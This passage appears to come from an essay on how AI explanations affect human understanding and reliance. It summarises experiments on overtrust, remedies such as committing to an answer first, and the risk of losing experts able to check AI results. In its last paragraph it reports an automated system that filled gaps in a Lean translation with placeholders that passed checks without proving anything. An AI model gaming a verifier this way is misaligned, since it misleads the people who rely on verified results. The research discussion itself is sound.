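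People rated their own understanding lower once they had tried to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A later calculation from two of the studies puts the effect at about half a standard deviation. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that people judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately. For example, someone who claims to know the capital of Peru can usually name it.

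One explanation is that people recognise roughly what kind of thing a device is and what it does, and mistake this for knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may also confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact. Anyone who uses a chatbot every day could easily make that mistake. Training may not prevent such overconfidence, since Gaviria and Corredor cite a finding that graduates overrate how well they can explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics.

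It is less clear why the ratings fall. Meyers (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If so, people may lose some confidence in general, not only because they found a particular gap. Asking readers to repeat an AI's explanation in their own words might therefore make them more modest without showing them what they got wrong. Asking them to predict the model's behaviour and then running the model would show them their mistakes.

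An explanation may make the illusion of understanding worse. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* notes that learners seem particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when somebody has just explained something to them.

### When people can see the formula

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing how a model works helps people use it. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of Manhattan apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw a formula that added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw a longer formula with eight features, and others saw only the predictions. The models made the same predictions for all ordinary apartments, so any difference in people's behaviour on those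 apartments came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the short formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so the model was more simulatable for them in Lipton's sense. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. On average, people would have made better estimates by copying the model's predictions.

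The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model valued the two extra bathrooms at $700,000, the same as 700 square feet of floor space, and its prediction was far too high. People who saw a formula corrected the prediction less than people who did not, even though anyone who looks at the formula with this apartment in mind can see the mistake. A repeat with 750 new people and prices closer to the national median gave the same result.

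Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In a later analysis, they found that people with the eight-feature formula, who had the most information, were the worst at guessing the model's predictions. The participants were not property valuers, and the finding about mistakes is based on only a few unusual apartments. Still, the people who could best predict the model were no better at noticing when it was wrong, so the experiments distinguish two abilities that are easy to confuse.

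### Reasons that make bad advice persuasive

Many early studies reported that people make better decisions when an AI explains its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was much better at the task than the people. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI's help, but the AI alone would have scored 87%. When the AI is that much better, an explanation can raise people's scores just by persuading them to agree with the AI more often.

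Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some saw an explanation as well. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that supported the AI's answer. For the logic questions, an expert wrote the explanations because the researchers found no automated method that could produce reasonable ones.

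| Judging beer reviews | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 82% |
| AI alone | 84% |
| People with the AI's recommendation and confidence | 89% |
| People with the recommendation, confidence and an explanation | 88% |

People and the AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. As in the bank example, two opposite effects offset each other in the average. On beer reviews and logic questions, explanations tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues think they may have learned from this to rely on it less.

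### Studies with language models

Both studies used models that are now outdated, a price formula and a text classifier, and people could not ask them questions. In 2025, Sunnie Kim and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, both correct and incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

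Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in the same year that people overestimated how often a language model's answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. This is a particular worry for interpretability, where an explainer can produce several paragraphs about a single token.

The average effect across many such experiments seems close to zero. Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* quotes a review of more than 300 measured effects, which found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. This average could hide large effects on particular people. *Examining Interactions Between User Characteristics and Explanation Modalities on Inducing Complementarity* (2025) found that the effect of an explanation in a location-guessing task depended on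 the user's experience and openness.

Explanations can also make people reject an AI's advice for no benefit. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule an AI if its explanation highlighted gender instead of details relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but their decisions to overrule the AI were no more accurate.

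Explanations improve people's judgement in some experiments. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) asked 731 people to find the way out of mazes with advice from a simulated AI. When a maze was hard to solve and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers. They seemed to weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and an explanation helped if it reduced the effort. By this reasoning, a neuron's description should be more useful with a few of the relevant passages beside it, because a reader can compare the two in seconds. Readers have no similarly quick way to check a two-page account of why a model is honest.

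### Remedies that researchers have tested

One remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had about 1,000 people estimate all the prices before telling them that a model existed. This time, people who saw a formula were as good at correcting the model's mistakes as people who did not. But every participant gave estimates first, so the only evidence that this helped is a comparison with the earlier experiments, which differed in other ways too.

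In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared ways of presenting AI advice in a randomised experiment with 199 people. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

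A warning about unusual cases can also help. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed a randomly chosen half of 800 people a message that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those who saw the message made estimates further from the model's inflated prediction, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. But the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. In practice, a second program would have to detect unusual cases, and it would miss some and flag some ordinary ones.

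Counter-arguments have had less success. Bansal and colleagues tested them on beer reviews, showing them only when the AI was unsure. If the AI's confidence was below 89.2%, as it was for half the reviews, the screen also highlighted the words that supported the opposite answer. People then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly.

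Steyvers and colleagues had better results when they changed the wording of a language model's explanations to match its internal confidence, so that it sounded doubtful when it was more likely to be wrong. People's confidence in its answers then matched its accuracy more closely. This method depends on the model having a reasonable estimate of its own reliability. The activation oracles described earlier did not express such an estimate in their answers.

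### Illusions of understanding in science

Scientists can also mistake a good explanation for their own understanding, as *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues from Keil's experiments. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett, who warned in 2024 that AI could lead science to produce more while understanding less, describe three illusions that AI tools may encourage:

- **Explanatory depth:** scientists think they understand a phenomenon better than they do because an AI tool models it well.
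- **Exploratory breadth:** they think they are considering every hypothesis they could test, but consider only those that suit the tool.
- **Objectivity:** they think the tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, although it reflects its training data and its developers' choices.

Interpretability researchers might mistake labels for understanding. They might also neglect attention patterns because their tool takes these patterns as given, or treat the labels as neutral measurements even though a language model chose the words. Messeri and Crockett make an argument about risks and did not run an experiment. The direct evidence is strongest for the illusion of depth, which is the risk of mistaking labels for understanding.

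That illusion is also much older than AI. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) recount in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that in the 1690s Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely. His verbal explanation, however, would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Shiffrin and colleagues think people are especially likely to mistake prediction for understanding when a model predicts well, and they include ChatGPT among such models.

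Incomplete understanding does less harm when people also test the result. Shiffrin and colleagues mention that aircraft manufacturers have equations for the flow of air but still test their designs in wind tunnels. An AI developer with a satisfying explanation of a model can likewise keep testing the model. The illusion of understanding becomes dangerous mainly if the developer stops testing because of the explanation.

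### Losing the people who can check

Over a longer period, reliance on AI might leave fewer people able to question its results. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, makes this argument about mathematics in the United States. In outline it runs:

1. AI systems increasingly produce results that somebody needs to inspect.
2. Inspecting them takes judgement that people acquire only through years of training.
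3. Once machines can do the work, institutions see less reason to pay for the training.
4. A country that stops training such people cannot replace them quickly.
5. So it may come to depend on results that nobody there can inspect.

The small network that does clock arithmetic illustrates the second premise. Park points out that researchers could decode it only because they recognised the Fourier methods it used. People with the same access but without that training could not have worked out what it was doing.

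The third premise has less support. Park reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026, but attributes the wider decline mainly to budget cuts and uncertainty about federal money. The essay doesn't show that AI caused any of this, and Park, who is arguing for more funding, has a reason to stress the danger.

Some evidence from medicine suggests that people who use AI lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found precancerous growths in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before they started using it. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics could explain some of the fall.

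A natural reply to Park is that specialists have always relied on work they cannot check. A biologist trusts a statistics program without reading its code, and a judge trusts a chemist's report. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) argues that scientists' understanding may be as partial as other people's, and that science succeeds because scientists learn to draw on understanding that exists elsewhere.

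The reply shows that most readers of an AI's explanation don't need to be able to check it themselves, but it depends on somebody being able to. The engineers who design an airliner's wing cannot check the turbine blades, but they can ask people who can. Park worries that for some AI results, nobody will be able to do the checking. A country could avoid this with a fairly small number of experts, as long as they stay in practice and have access to the systems. Park wants public institutions that can examine the most advanced models independently of the companies that build them.

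Park also wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form that a program can check, but accepts that a valid proof may rest on false premises. Such checks still need experts, Park argues, because somebody has to know what the definitions should mean to notice when a formally correct file proves nothing. One team asked an automated system to translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean. Lean's library lacked some of the number theory, and the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed Lean's checks without proving the missing results. Another team completed a translation only by assuming the two deepest results it needed.
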